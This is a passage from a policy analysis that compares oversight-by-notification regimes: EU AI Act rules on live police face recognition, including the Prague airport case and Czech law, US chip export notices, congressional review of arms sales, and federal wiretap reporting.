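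That is a good reason for secrecy during the search and until any trial is over, but a much weaker one two years later, when a public record of the place, purpose and outcome would seldom endanger any proceedings. The Act does not provide for such a delayed record. FRA has asked for further safeguards after interviewing police and other experts, observing police work and surveying the public. According to FRA's *Data protection, privacy and new technologies*, these include independent oversight and limits on identifying people at peaceful assemblies. Article 5 sets no specific limit for assemblies, although a country may add one.

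### Searches of recorded footage

If the live search had failed, the police could have searched the station's recordings the next morning under looser rules. The Act's drafters wanted to prevent evasion, so a short delay is not enough to turn a live search into a search of recordings. But the European Commission considers a delay significant at least when the person has probably left the place. Article 5 and its list of offences then no longer apply.

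In one of the Commission's examples, the organiser of a street protest fails to notify the city three days ahead, which is an offence in the country concerned. The police find the organiser by comparing recordings from street cameras with photographs on social media. The AI Act does not prohibit this, although the Commission calls it questionable under data protection law. The Commission based the example on a case against Russia in which the European Court of Human Rights found the use of face recognition disproportionate.

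Article 26(10) of the Act sets separate conditions for face recognition on recordings. Police who use it to search for a suspect or a convicted person must request authorisation beforehand or within 48 hours, unless they are first trying to identify a possible suspect from objective facts linked to the offence. They must note each search in the police file, which the regulators can ask to see, and send the regulators yearly reports that may combine many searches, but they do not have to notify them of each search. In the station case, the 48-hour rule would cover a search for the man but not one for the girl, because she is a victim.

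These conditions were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, a law that amends the AI Act, took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*. The law postpones the rules for high-risk systems in biometrics and several other fields until 2 December 2027, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Article 26(10) sets one of the duties on users of such systems, so the postponement almost certainly covers it. It probably also covers the requirement that these systems log the start and end of each use. Regulators could use these logs to check whether police had notified every live search.

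Until then, searches of recordings depend on data protection law and national law, while the duties in Article 5 already apply to live searches. A police force that finds those duties burdensome can often avoid them by recording the crowd and searching the footage later. The delay could be disastrous when a child is missing, but it makes little difference to the police when they want to identify a protester.

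### The first two years

The ban on live face recognition and its exceptions have applied since 2 February 2025, but the Commission has given two dates for enforcement. Its guidelines give 2 August 2025 for the chapters on governance, enforcement and penalties. The European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), its May 2026 review of the prohibitions, gives 2 August 2026 for the enforcement rules. This seems to be because the Act's penalties took effect a year before its chapter on market surveillance. The authorities therefore still lacked some of their powers when the Future of Privacy Forum found no announced enforcement early in 2026.

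The review contains little evidence about how the exceptions work. Countries were still designating their authorities, and most of those consulted saw no need to change the list of prohibitions. They told the European Commission that they had too little practical experience and too few concrete cases to judge it. The meeting on the prohibitions took place in May 2025, only three months after they began to apply, so these answers are older than the review's date suggests. One country proposed banning AI systems meant to develop or distribute malware, which would presumably require exceptions for people who test computer defences. The Commission thought that other EU laws seemed to cover the risk, but it will keep the idea under review.

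Experience with the rules may now start to accumulate. *Italy switches on real-time facial recognition* (McConvey, 2026) reported on 1 October that Italy had begun to use live face recognition, and FRA says that police in a growing number of EU countries use remote biometric identification or are considering it.

By early December 2026, however, the Commission did not appear to have published a yearly report on live face recognition or the template for the national reports. Article 5 sets no date for the first yearly report. It also requires national reports only from authorities that have received notices, so if a country is missing from the eventual totals, its police may never have used live face recognition, or they may have used it without notifying anyone.

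## What EU states have done with the exception

Until the Commission publishes its totals, evidence about the exception has to come from individual countries. The best-documented case is Prague's Václav Havel Airport, where Czech police ran live face recognition for years. They switched it off in August 2025, and a court allowed them to restart it that December. According to danovky.cz's *Face recognition at airports gets green light from High Court*, this case was the first time anyone had applied Article 5 in practice.

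### The Prague cameras before the ban

Accounts differ on when the facial recognition system at Prague airport began operating. EDRi's *Czech police forced to turn off facial recognition cameras* gives 2018, and Radio Prague International's *Prague Airport halts facial recognition over EU AI rules* gives 2019. Expats.cz's *AI facial recognition cleared to return to Prague airport under strict limits* (2026) reports that the system was first installed in 2015 and improved in 2019. The software compared passing faces with a police database of "persons of interest", which could include anyone whose presence at the airport might reasonably help police with a crime or a search.

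The police say that the system led them to detain 155 people, all subject to arrest warrants, detention orders or prison sentences. That is about two a month, counting from 2019 to the end of June 2025. The figure does not show how many travellers the cameras scanned, how many they wrongly flagged, or how many of the 155 an ordinary passport check would have caught.

Iuridicum Remedium (IuRe), a Czech digital-rights group and member of EDRi, objected in 2021. Its lawyers argued that police could process biometric data only if a special law expressly allowed it, and the group complained to the data protection authority. In a Prague court case, *10 A 23/2023*, a claimant challenged the refusal to answer five points of an information request about the airport system, arguing that the answers would help people judge whether the system was legal. The government was meanwhile planning to extend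 face detection to more of the airport, and the State Security Council took note of a progress report on the extension in January 2025 (*Usnesení Bezpečnostní rady státu ze dne 7. ledna 2025 č. 8*, 2025).

The data protection authority took almost four years to finish its inspection. According to its annual report, Úřad pro ochranu osobních údajů's *Výroční zpráva 2025*, the system conflicted with the Law Enforcement Directive because none of the several Czech police act provisions that the police cited as their legal basis expressly allowed the use of biometric data to identify a particular person. The authority did not fault the police for failing to assess the system's impact or consult the authority beforehand, because the system had started before the Czech law containing those duties took effect.

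### What switched the cameras off

The finding did not oblige the police to do anything. Under Czech law, an inspection report only establishes facts and lists the rules broken. The authority needs separate proceedings to order a remedy or impose a penalty. The finding became public when IuRe obtained it through an information request in the summer of 2025.

The police kept using the cameras for six months after the EU ban took effect on 2 February 2025. They had no court authorisation, so EDRi argues that every day of this use was illegal. The police switched the system off and deleted the biometric data on 1 August 2025, when a new Czech law began requiring a judge's written permission for such systems. They gave this change as their reason for stopping.

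The timing and the police's explanation suggest that the need for prior authorisation ended the scanning. The complaint and the inspection may have helped indirectly by making it harder for the government to leave the system without a legal basis. But the government did not write the law to remove the cameras, and IuRe had opposed the bill because it seemed designed to keep them running.

Notification seems to have played no role in the case. Article 5 had required notice of each use since February, yet the only police message in the authority's account was a report that the system was off. A notice would also have added little, because the regulator had known about the cameras since 2021 and the press had covered them. In the earlier model's terms, discovery was already certain, but it led to no response with consequences for the police.

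The police then went five months without a permit, mostly because they did not apply for one until December. The law gives a judge 30 days to decide on a complete application, and the High Court in Prague granted the permit in a decision dated 30 December 2025. In late February 2026 the system was still off. The police were preparing to restart it and promised to announce the details in advance.

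### What the Czech law requires

*Zákon č. 230/2025 Sb* (2025), published in the official gazette, Sbírka zákonů, allows live face recognition only in an "isolated system", which it defines as one covering a fixed area within an international airport. The definition is geographic, though the Prague system is also cut off from the internet. Trojánek, who writes for IuRe, says in *Biometric surveillance in the Czech Republic* that the interior ministry added the airport limit only after civil-society groups objected. Trojánek also reads the ministry's explanatory memorandum as allowing for other public places to be added later.

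The permitted purposes closely follow the three in Article 5. A presiding judge of the High Court must approve the system in advance. The police must describe the exact area, the period and the categories of people they will put on the watchlist. They must also summarise their fundamental rights impact assessment and, if they have used the system before, account for the people they added to the watchlist.

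The judge approves categories of people, and the police then choose the individuals. One category covers people whom police may lawfully arrest for an offence on the AI Act's list that carries a maximum sentence of at least four years. Another covers suspects in any other offence, if there is reason to fear that they would injure or kill someone by completing or repeating it. A third covers people for whom police have announced a search, because their life or health may be in danger or because the law allows their detention for reasons unrelated to a crime.

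The second category is the most open to dispute. Article 5 refers to an imminent threat to life, whereas the category mentions only a reasonable fear of harm. A separate clause, however, limits the watchlist to people whose data the police need for one of the permitted purposes, and requires the threat to be immediate. The category's breadth depends on how strictly the police, and whoever checks them, apply that clause.

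To look for someone outside the categories, the police must submit a request to the judge that names that person. In an emergency, they can start the search at once and apply within 24 hours. If the judge refuses, they must stop the search and destroy the data.

| Police action | Who hears of it | When | What the recipient can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operate the system | High Court judge | Before | Refuse, or allow only part |
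| Begin using it | Data protection authority | Within 72 hours of the start | Inspect, and open proceedings |
| Add someone from an approved category | Data protection officer named in the application | Within 24 hours | Have the person removed |
| Add someone outside the categories | High Court judge | Before, or within 24 hours in an emergency | Refuse, which ends the search |
| Search the stored face data | Judge, then data protection authority | Permission before, notice within 72 hours | Judge can refuse; authority can inspect |

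The notification duty in the third row is unusually strong. The police must notify the data protection officer within a day of adding any person from an approved category, and must take the person off the list if the officer disagrees. Its weakness is that, under the Law Enforcement Directive, a police force designates its own data protection officer. The officer is supposed to act independently, but will be questioning colleagues' decisions, perhaps many times a week. How often the officer objects would be a better test of the system than the number of permits, but the law does not require anyone to publish it.

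The last row concerns data about travellers the police were not looking for. The system stores the face data it produces, with the time and camera, for 90 days. Trojánek reports that the government had agreed to cut this to 30 days while the law was still a bill, but the published law sets the period at 90. Police can search this data only in cases involving a listed serious offence. They need a judge's permission for each search and must then notify the data protection authority. This notification duty goes further than the AI Act, which does not require police to notify a regulator of each search of recorded footage.

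These notices are only as complete as the police's records. In a separate inspection, the Czech data protection authority (Úřad pro ochranu osobních údajů) found that the police had not consistently logged access to recordings from officers' body cameras. People could have viewed the footage without leaving a record of who they were or why they viewed it. If access to the airport data also went unlogged, the authority would have no way to tell that a notice was missing.

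Unlike Article 5, the Czech law specifically makes it an offence to fail to report the use of the system or fail to tell the officer about a new name. Exceeding the area, period or categories in the permit is also an offence.

### The High Court's permit

The police divided the airport into two zones. According to epravo.cz's *Povolení kamerového systému s identifikací osob na letišti* (2026), the first lies beyond the security check or, for flights leaving the Schengen area, beyond border control, and includes cameras in the automatic passport gates. The second covers the arrival and departure halls, which anyone can enter.

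Recital 19 of the AI Act does not count border control areas as publicly accessible, and it mentions airports as places that may contain both publicly accessible and other spaces. The police might therefore have argued that Article 5 did not apply to some cameras in the first zone. The Czech law's permit rules cover the whole airport, so they apply to those cameras either way.

The court accepted that the system interferes with privacy and could make people feel constantly watched. It still found the scanning necessary because airports are crowded, crime is frequent there, and ordinary recordings, border checks or more guards could not identify a wanted person as quickly or reliably. Pitterlingová's *Authorization of Biometric Identification CCTV Systems at Prague Airport* mentions travellers with altered documents, whom a passport check can miss. The court also thought that more physical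 checks and random searches would intrude on passengers more than cameras do.

The court relied heavily on the limits the police had proposed. The cameras are at busy points and do not cover shops or rest areas, few people have access to the results, and a person has to assess every match. The judge, Roman Horáček, also said the mere presence of the system could deter crime. This is a weaker reason than the others, because general deterrence is not among Article 5's purposes and could justify cameras almost anywhere.

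The permit's duration and the number and position of the cameras are secret for reasons of security and intelligence work. The law sets a maximum of 12 months, so if the period began with the decision, the permit cannot run beyond the end of December 2026. It can be renewed any number of times, for up to a year each time. The court called the fixed period a key safeguard against permanent, routine use, and a renewal lets a judge examine what the police did in the previous year. Whether this is an effective check depends on the judge, because only the police take part in the proceedings and nobody can appeal.

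### Can a year of scanning be one use?

Article 5 requires an authorisation for each use. IuRe's main objection to the bill was that a court could approve "predefined categories of persons". Trojánek argued that virtually anyone might then end up in the database and that the AI Act's basic check would disappear. The claim about the database is too strong for the law as passed, because the police can add someone under a category only if that person is liable to arrest or detention, or is the subject of an announced search for a person in danger. A judge will already have ordered the arrest of many of these people. But that judge was not asked whether to scan every passenger in the departure hall to find them, and the High Court judge who approved the scanning does not see their names.

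The police have a practical case for a standing permit, because a fugitive may land at any hour and officers usually do not know which airport or day to name in a request. Requiring a separate decision for each of several hundred people would either overwhelm the court or make its approval a formality. Reviewing the whole system carefully once a year might protect passengers better than rushing through hundreds of individual decisions.

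This is hard to reconcile with the European Commission's guidelines, however. The Prague permit resembles the approval of the installation in the Commission's railway station example, where police still need an authorisation to look for a particular person. The Commission also wants police to have some reason to expect the wanted person at the place they scan, and a Czech arrest warrant does not usually provide one. The permit is probably not enough under the Commission's reading, at least for people added under a category. But the guidelines do not bind courts, and because there is no right of appeal, the question may reach the EU's Court of Justice only if a defendant caught by the cameras raises it.

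How much a notification duty can reveal also depends on what counts as one use. The Czech law requires a report within 72 hours of the start of use, and elsewhere it refers to a "use" against one named person that can last 12 months. If a year of operation counts as one use, the police must send the regulator only one notice a year, before the system has produced results worth examining. A system covering the whole airport could then appear in the Commission's totals as a single authorisation, the same as one covering three station doors for six hours.

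Under the Czech law, the notice also goes only to the data protection authority. The law does not mention the market surveillance authority, which Article 5 also names. A draft law would give both roles to the same office, but it had not passed by the end of 2025. That office began 27 inspections in 2025 and completed 13. Submissions to it rose by more than 68% in a year, and its chairman warned that it had already exhausted its reserves before taking on any new digital duties.

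Other governments have to settle the same points, because Article 5 leaves the detailed rules on requesting and issuing authorisations to national law. Sweden's law took effect on 1 July 2026, and the German Bundestag passed a federal police bill the same month. The provisions to check in any such law are those on how long one authorisation lasts and whether it must name the person sought.

### Avoiding the duty by definition

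The Czech police accepted that their airport system was live face recognition. But a government that describes its system differently may not have to give notice, because the notification duty in Article 5 applies only to real-time remote biometric identification.

Ireland's 2026 Act on recording devices for the Garda, the national police, permits "biometric analysis", which the minister distinguished from the "biometric identification" in the AI Act. The two do differ. Software that finds every appearance of a man in a red jacket in a week of recordings saves officers days of viewing, but does not by itself tell them who he is. If the software compares his face with a photograph of a named suspect, however, it does identify him. EU courts interpret the terms of EU legislation independently of national labels, so the minister's distinction would not decide whether a particular use counts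 as biometric identification under the AI Act.

Ireland can also argue that, under Recital 40 of the AI Act, its special treaty terms on police and judicial cooperation exempt it from the rules on live face recognition in some circumstances. If the Garda analyse only stored footage, Article 5 does not apply to them anyway.

In Hungary, whether Article 5 applies to police face recognition can depend on when police compare the faces. In March 2025 parliament banned assemblies that break the country's law against depicting homosexuality to minors, in practice the Budapest Pride march, and allowed police to use face recognition to identify people who attended anyway. The government defended the ban as protecting children. Attending is a minor offence punished with a fine, far less serious than any offence on the AI Act's list. If police compared faces during the march, no judge could lawfully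 authorise it under Article 5. If they photographed the crowd and compared faces after people had gone home, the Commission would probably regard that as a search of recordings, and the police would owe no notice under Article 5.

A marcher would see little difference between the two, since the same camera photographs their face and they are fined either way. Other law still applies, including the data protection rules, which require strict necessity for biometric processing, and the human-rights ruling against Russia. But a challenge on these grounds comes after the search, and someone has to discover the search first.

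Czech police have a similar tool. According to EDRi, they can compare a photograph of an unknown person with about 20 million identity card and passport photos. The police say one use is identifying the dead. EDRi points out that the tool could also identify people at a demonstration, and argues that it too lacks a proper legal basis. Using the airport cameras now requires a High Court judge, a data protection officer and a report to the regulator, but none of those requirements applies when an officer uploads a photograph the next day.

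## Notice before acting: exports of chips and arms

Czech police notify the data protection authority only after they switch on the airport cameras, so the notice cannot prevent the first days of scanning. A waiting period between notice and action gives whoever receives the notice a chance to object first. American law requires waiting periods for exports of certain computer chips and for large arms sales. Governments also use advance notice for some transfers of banned chemicals and in arrangements to examine AI models before release.

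The value of the delay depends on how the recipient uses it. Silence normally counts as consent, so the shipment goes ahead if an overworked official never opens the file.

Extra time can also help the buyers that a control targets. Companies complained that BIS, the Commerce Department's export-control agency, gave too little warning of its October 2022 chip controls. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) answers that six months' warning would have let Chinese buyers stockpile equipment and parts. A waiting period avoids this only because the notifier may not ship until it ends.

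### Which chips need a notice

BIS created the chip exception, called Notified Advanced Computing (NAC), in October 2023, in the same rule that tightened the controls. In *Request for OMB Emergency Review and Approval of Information Collection 0694-0088*, BIS official Eileen Albanese (2023) explained to the White House budget office, which had to approve the new paperwork, that the exception covers two groups of chips. The first is data-centre chips that are less powerful than those under the main controls. The second is chips that score 4,800 or more for "total processing performance" but that the maker did not design or market for data centres, such as fast graphics cards for gamers. The score combines how many operations a chip performs per second with the length of the numbers it works on. A data-centre chip above the main limits cannot use the exception and needs a licence.

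Exporters must give notice of shipments to Macau and to countries under an American arms embargo, which include China. The rule in BIS's § 740.8 also covers companies headquartered in those places, wherever they operate, so a Shanghai firm's subsidiary in a third country counts as a Chinese buyer. The exception is generally unavailable if the sale needs a licence for another reason, such as sanctions or a restriction on that buyer.

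The companion exception, Advanced Computing Authorized (ACA), requires no notice. It covers the same chips when they go to certain other countries of security concern. The exporter still needs a written purchase order, as under NAC.

ACA also covers transfers within China. A company in Shenzhen that received its chips after a full review may pass them to another company in Shenzhen without telling BIS, unless another restriction applies. This weakens one of the strictest features of NAC, the rule in BIS's filing guidance that a notice may name only one end user and may not include a distributor. The guidance presumably excludes distributors because they would obscure who gets the chips, but an end user who later resells the chips can obscure this in much the same way.

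### The 25-day review

Suppose an American company wants to sell 2,000 graphics cards to a games studio in Shanghai. It obtains a purchase order, fills in the licence application form and enters "NAC" in the box for special purposes. It gives the card's total processing performance and its performance density, which relates that performance to the chip's size. It also attaches a data sheet showing how it designed and marketed the card. One notice can list up to six items, though BIS recommends one model per notice.

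The 25 calendar days start when BIS registers the notice. BIS said in the 2023 rule it intended to review notices with the other export-control agencies. If they object, BIS tells the company that it needs a licence. Otherwise the company receives a confirmation number, which it enters in its electronic export filing.

The confirmation number makes the duty harder to ignore. A New York officer could carry out a stop without reporting it, but an exporter who skips the notice has no number to put in the filing, and would have to misdescribe the shipment or send it without a filing. In terms of the earlier model, either choice probably raises the chance of discovery. The requirement does not affect a smuggler who never meant to file anything.

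The 25 days are more than a formality. McClafferty and Mince (2024), in *BIS Clarifies Notification and Licensing Requirements*, warned clients that BIS's December 2023 answers to common questions "curb any assumption" of routine clearance. Albanese's memo describes the procedure as "a prior notification and approval process".

An objection from BIS can end the sale. Under the 2023 rule, BIS would presume denial of licences for China and the other embargoed countries, except for certain items that it would review case by case. Where the presumption applied, a company told to seek a licence could expect a refusal. BIS can make this demand without a court order or a vote, so it can stop a shipment easily.

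The deadline helps exporters, because a company that knows it will have an answer in 25 days can promise a delivery date. According to Albanese, BIS wanted to expand its controls without burdening companies unnecessarily. But the deadline also limits how thoroughly officials can check a buyer they have never heard of.

### Designing a chip to fit under the limit

A performance limit gives chip makers a reason to design products that fall just below it. Suppose the limit is 4,800 and a company's best chip scores 6,000. The company can disable or slow down about a fifth of the chip to bring its score to 4,700, then legally sell it without a licence. A customer who wanted 1,000 of the original chips can get the same nominal performance from about 1,280 of the weaker ones. The customer pays more for chips, electricity and connections, but may still be able to train the same AI model.

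Lowering the limit would catch this chip, along with more ordinary products that nobody meant to restrict. The company could then design another chip below the new limit, or split a large chip into several small ones that each have a low score. A test of performance density helps against splitting, because each small chip still has high performance for its area.

The notice requirement gives BIS an intermediate option for chips just below the limits. Export Compliance Daily's *Census Issues AES Codes for Exports Under BIS License Exception NAC* (2024) reports that notices must give the shipment's volume, value and parties. Albanese said the purpose was to evaluate the national security risk that chips in this range pose. BIS can therefore object to one sale without changing the rule for other exporters. The notices should also help it decide where to set the next limit, because they show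 which new products companies are trying to sell.

But the range that requires notice also has a lower limit, and companies can design chips that fall below it. A company might also try to keep a chip from being classed as a data-centre chip by removing every mention of data centres from its brochures. This should not be enough, because the classification depends on the chip's design as well as its marketing. Officials must still judge the design largely from documents that the seller provides.

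### How often does BIS object?

Section 740.8 does not require BIS to publish how many notices companies file, how often it demands a licence, or how many of those licences it then grants. These figures would show how the exception works in practice. When a commenter on the 2022 controls asked for fuller licensing statistics, BIS replied that a statute requires it to withhold certain information unless release is in the national interest, with limited exceptions for requests from congressional committees.

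The statute protects confidential business information. A yearly total would normally reveal little about any one company, but few companies make advanced chips, so a total for one type of chip might reveal a competitor's sales. BIS could reduce this risk by combining several types or delaying publication.

Without these figures, an outsider cannot tell whether BIS grants the exception almost automatically or companies have stopped using it because BIS always objects. The first would suggest that the notices only record sales, and the second that the exception has become a ban in practice. A low number of notices would not prove the second, since Chinese customers may have bought other chips instead.

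BIS has since changed the controls around the exception. Its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) revised the chip controls and added one on the weights (the learned numerical values) of certain advanced AI models. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) changed how the agency reviews licence applications for certain semiconductors. NAC and ACA were both still licence exceptions in March 2026, according to CustomsMobile's *Part 740—License Exceptions*.

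A change in licensing policy can change the effect of a notice even if the notice procedure stays the same. An objection to the notice mainly delays the sale if BIS readily grants licences for the chip, but ends it if BIS refuses nearly all of them. In May 2026 BIS also issued guidance on enforcing licence requirements for companies headquartered in China and the other embargoed places. BIS's *Frequently Asked Questions about Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements* (2026) confirms that the guidance applies to the most powerful class of chips and to products containing them.

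### Arms sales and Congress

Section 36 of the Arms Export Control Act requires the president to notify Congress before the government concludes a major arms sale. It covers sales by the US government and sales by companies, which need an export licence from the State Department. The waiting period and the sale value that triggers it depend on the buyer. The figures below come from *Arms Sales* (2026), a report by Congress's research staff, the Congressional Research Service.

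| | NATO and its members, Japan, Australia, South Korea, Israel, New Zealand | Other buyers |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting period | 15 days | 30 days |
| Major defence equipment | $25 million or more | $14 million or more |
| Other defence articles and services | $100 million or more | $50 million or more |
| Design and construction, government sales only | $300 million or more | $200 million or more |
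| Certain firearms, commercial sales only | $1 million or more | $1 million or more |

During this time the government may not issue its formal offer to the buyer or, for a commercial sale, the export licence. Days when Congress is in recess count toward the period.

A value limit, like a performance limit, gives sellers a reason to evade it, and a seller might divide one $26 million order into two of $13 million. The Act specifically addresses another way to avoid the notice requirement, which is to describe a modest weapon to Congress and deliver a better one. For ten years after the notice, the president must report any upgrade that makes the equipment more capable or sensitive than Congress was told, and must do so at least 45 days before delivery. A sufficiently expensive upgrade requires a new notice and a new waiting period.

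Congress can stop a sale by passing a joint resolution of disapproval, but the president can veto the resolution. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, so if every senator votes, 34 of the 100 are enough to sustain it.

The timetable is another obstacle. A senator who wants a vote must usually give the Foreign Relations Committee ten days before moving to remove the resolution from the committee. For a commercial sale to a close ally, that leaves only about five days of the waiting period. For government sales to those allies, the committee gets five days instead of ten. In the House, the Act provides no way to force a resolution out of the Foreign Affairs Committee, so the committee can prevent a vote by doing nothing.

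Congress could originally stop a sale by concurrent resolution, which both chambers pass and the president cannot veto. The Supreme Court ruled in 1983 that Congress could not use this kind of device to overturn executive decisions, and Congress replaced it with joint resolutions, which the president can veto.

### What Congress has achieved

Congress has never blocked an arms sale through a joint resolution of disapproval, though members have often tried to block sales. The Congressional Research Service's *Fact Sheet* (2022) counts 172 concurrent and 102 joint resolutions introduced between 1974 and May 2022.

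The notices have had more effect than this record shows. In 1981 the House voted against selling radar surveillance aircraft to Saudi Arabia. President Reagan then gave Congress written commitments about the sale, and the Senate allowed it to proceed. Congress later passed a law requiring the president to certify, before delivery, that those commitments had been met.

Five years later, Reagan proposed selling Saudi Arabia 1,700 Sidewinder missiles, 100 Harpoon missiles, and 200 launchers and 600 reloads for the Stinger, a shoulder-fired anti-aircraft missile. The Senate voted 73 to 22 to block the sale, and the House voted 356 to 62. Reagan vetoed the resolution but promised the same day to leave out the Stingers. The Senate then voted 66 to 34 for an override, one vote short of the two-thirds needed, and the other missiles went to Saudi Arabia. Reagan probably gave up the Stingers to get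 enough senators to uphold his veto, in which case the resolution changed the sale even though it failed.

Notice seems to have mattered less in 2016, when members of Congress objected to using American military aid to help Pakistan buy eight F-16 fighters. A resolution against the sale failed, but the US government told Pakistan to pay with its own money, and the offer expired when Pakistan did not accept in time. The lawmakers' influence seems to have come mainly from their control over the aid.

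The Congressional Research Service thinks opposition in Congress has affected the timing and contents of some sales and may have dissuaded presidents from proposing others. Nobody can count the sales that presidents quietly dropped. The historical cases make some influence likely but do not show how often it occurs.

Congress exerts much of this influence before the formal notice. Since 1976, the executive branch has told the two foreign affairs committees about major sales in advance, and a system introduced in 2012 gives the committees 20 to 40 days to ask questions. Because the talks are confidential, officials can change a proposal without publicly embarrassing the buyer. A lawmaker with serious concerns can place a "hold" on the sale, and the State Department generally does not send the formal notice while the hold lasts.

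No law requires the department to respect a hold. Stimson Center's *Eroding What's Left of Congressional Arms Transfer Oversight* calls holds "one of the few practical instruments" Congress has, and describes the executive's disregard of this informal review as a serious blow. Straight Arrow News' *Trump announces $7B arms sale, circumventing congressional review* reports that in February 2025 the administration announced more than $7 billion in arms sales to Israel while lawmakers were still reviewing the deal. A year later, Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, complained that the administration had also sidestepped review of a sale that included attack helicopters, according to Jewish Insider's *Meeks says Trump WH sidestepped congressional review on arms sale to Israel* (2026).

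### When the president declares an emergency

The president can skip the waiting period by stating that an emergency requires an immediate sale in the interests of national security. The formal notice must then include a detailed justification, so Congress may learn more about the sale than usual, but it loses the time to act before the government commits to the sale.

In May 2019 the Trump administration used this power for 22 transfers to Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Jordan. *U.S. Arms Sales to the Middle East* (Sharp, Blanchard and Thomas, 2019) puts their possible value at more than $8 billion. The Senate passed resolutions against all 22, and the House passed three of them. Trump vetoed those three and the Senate failed to override the vetoes, so the resolutions did not stop the sales.

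Earlier presidents also declared such emergencies, but the practice has become more common. The Biden administration declared them for Ukraine in 2022 and twice in 2024, and for Israel twice in December 2023. Secretary of State Marco Rubio declared one for Israel in February 2025. In March 2026, during the war with Iran, Rubio used emergency waivers to approve nearly $660 million of bombs for Israel, and then at least $16.5 billion of sales to the Emirates, Jordan and Kuwait, according to Responsible Statecraft's *Emergency waivers move arms for Israel, UAE to speed lane*. Another $8.6 billion for Israel and three Gulf states followed in May, as Breaking Defense's *US clears $8.6 billion arms sales to Middle East countries* (2026) reports. The March and May waivers covered roughly $26 billion of possible sales in about two months.

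The administration argues that its partners urgently need the weapons. The argument is most convincing for munitions that the United States can send at once, and some of the bombs for Israel were to come from existing stocks. Signing a contract sooner can also bring forward the delivery of weapons not yet built.

But the gain is small for those weapons. If production takes three years, a 30-day wait adds less than 3% to the delivery time. Responsible Statecraft points out that nearly all the State Department's announcements indicated that contractors still had to make the equipment. Elias Yousif of the Stimson Center, a Washington research institute, told the publication that skipping such a short wait suggests "this is about avoiding scrutiny". The long production times support his view for most of the equipment, though they don't rule out other motives, such as reassuring an ally under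 attack.

An American president who declares an arms-sale emergency does not need anyone's approval afterwards, unlike EU police who start scanning faces in an emergency. Congress can pass a resolution or an ordinary law to stop the weapons before delivery, but the president can veto either, and cancelling a signed contract may damage relations with the buyer and cost the government money.

Opposition to some sales has nevertheless grown. On 15 April 2026 the Senate rejected motions to take two resolutions against sales to Israel out of committee, by 40 to 59 for bulldozers and 36 to 63 for 1,000-pound bombs, according to Senate Democrats' *Wrap Up for Wednesday, April 15, 2026* (2026). Responsible Statecraft's *Senate again fails to block weapons to Israel* reports that only 27 Democrats voted to block sales in a similar attempt in July 2025. Supporters were still well short of a majority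 and of the two-thirds needed to override a veto.

In September 2026 the administration informally notified lawmakers of a $2.8 billion package for Israel that included 40,000 bombs of 2,000 pounds each. Meeks placed a hold on it the next day. Lee (2026), in *Top Democrat places hold on Trump administration’s plan to sell heavy bombs*, judged the hold unlikely to affect the sale, because Rubio could declare an emergency once the formal notice went to Congress. A sale of F-35 fighters to Saudi Arabia also still faced congressional review that month, and Morganbesser (2026), in *Saudi Arabia notches win with F-35 sale*, expected it to meet opposition.

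### An agency's objection and a legislature's vote

BIS can stop a chip shipment with one administrative decision. To block an arms sale, Congress needs a majority in both chambers, or two-thirds of each if the president vetoes the resolution. A chip exporter cannot shorten the 25-day wait by declaring an emergency, whereas the executive branch both gives notice of an arms sale and decides whether an emergency excuses it from waiting.

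Arms-sale notices have an advantage over chip notices because outsiders can read them. The Congressional Record, the official account of proceedings in Congress, prints their text, so journalists and campaigners can publicize their concerns and press for a vote. BIS reviews chip notices with other government agencies, and the NAC rule provides for no public version. A human-rights group with troubling information about a buyer in Shanghai would have no notice to respond to during the 25 days.

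BIS is also less independent than Congress because it belongs to the administration, which negotiates with China and may want a particular sale to go ahead for trade or diplomatic reasons. When the administration wants a sale, BIS's power to object is of little use, however quickly it can act. Congress can oppose a sale that the president wants, but under the present Act its opposition seldom has legal effect. Giving Congress an agency's power to stop a sale would mean requiring its approval for each one. That would replace notice with prior authorisation, and an unrelated dispute in Congress could delay weapons for an ally.

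## Yearly reports after the fact: US wiretaps

Congress learns of police wiretaps only after they have ended, in a report published each summer, whereas it learns of a major arms sale before the government commits to it. A judge has already authorised each wiretap, so the report serves mainly to show how prosecutors and judges use the power overall. Its supporters hope that offices will consider their applications more carefully if their numbers are published alongside those of other offices.

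### From the wiretap to Congress

Suppose detectives in Las Vegas stop listening to a suspected drug dealer's phone on 10 January 2025. Under *18 U.S.C. § 2519*, the judge who approved the wiretap reports it in January 2026, and the prosecutor who applied for it must do so by 31 March. The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts, which collects these reports from state and federal courts, reports to Congress in June, 17 months after the wiretap ended.

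According to the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts' *FAQs*, the judge's report gives the prosecutor's name, the suspected offence, the type and location of the device, and how long the wiretap lasted. The prosecutor's report adds the costs and results described earlier and any attempts to have the evidence thrown out. Neither report names the people under investigation.

The published tables list wiretaps individually, so a reader can find the extreme cases. Federal and state laws limit an original order to 30 days, but judges can extend it. According to the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts' *Wiretap Report 2024*, judges in Queens, New York, extended one drug wiretap 24 times, for a total of 683 days. The minimum information required in the EU's notices on live face recognition would not reveal a case like that.

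Congress has also used the reports to gather facts for a policy debate. Since 2000, they have had to show how often encryption stopped investigators from reading what they intercepted. The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts' *Wiretap Report 2025* counts 525 wiretaps in which investigators encountered encryption, and they could not decipher the messages in 486 of them. Legislators asking if encryption hinders the police can start from that figure, whether or not the reporting duty restrains anyone.

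A court or prosecutor with no wiretaps to report does not have to file anything. In 2025 the federal government, 44 states and three other jurisdictions had laws allowing wiretaps, but only 25 of these 48 reported using one. The other 23 may have had no wiretaps that year, or some of their judges and prosecutors may have ignored the duty to report them. Requiring a one-line statement of "none" would make it possible to tell these cases apart with little extra work.

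### Missing reports and false trends

Judges and prosecutors reported 1,735 wiretaps for 2025, 24% fewer than the year before. The total includes 329 wiretaps for which only the judge's report arrived, without the prosecutor's data on costs and results.

| Year | Wiretaps reported | No prosecutor's data, federal | No prosecutor's data, state | Share of all wiretaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 3,554 | 962 | 119 | 30% |
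| 2024 | 2,297 | 402 | 156 | 24% |
| 2025 | 1,735 | 249 | 80 | 19% |

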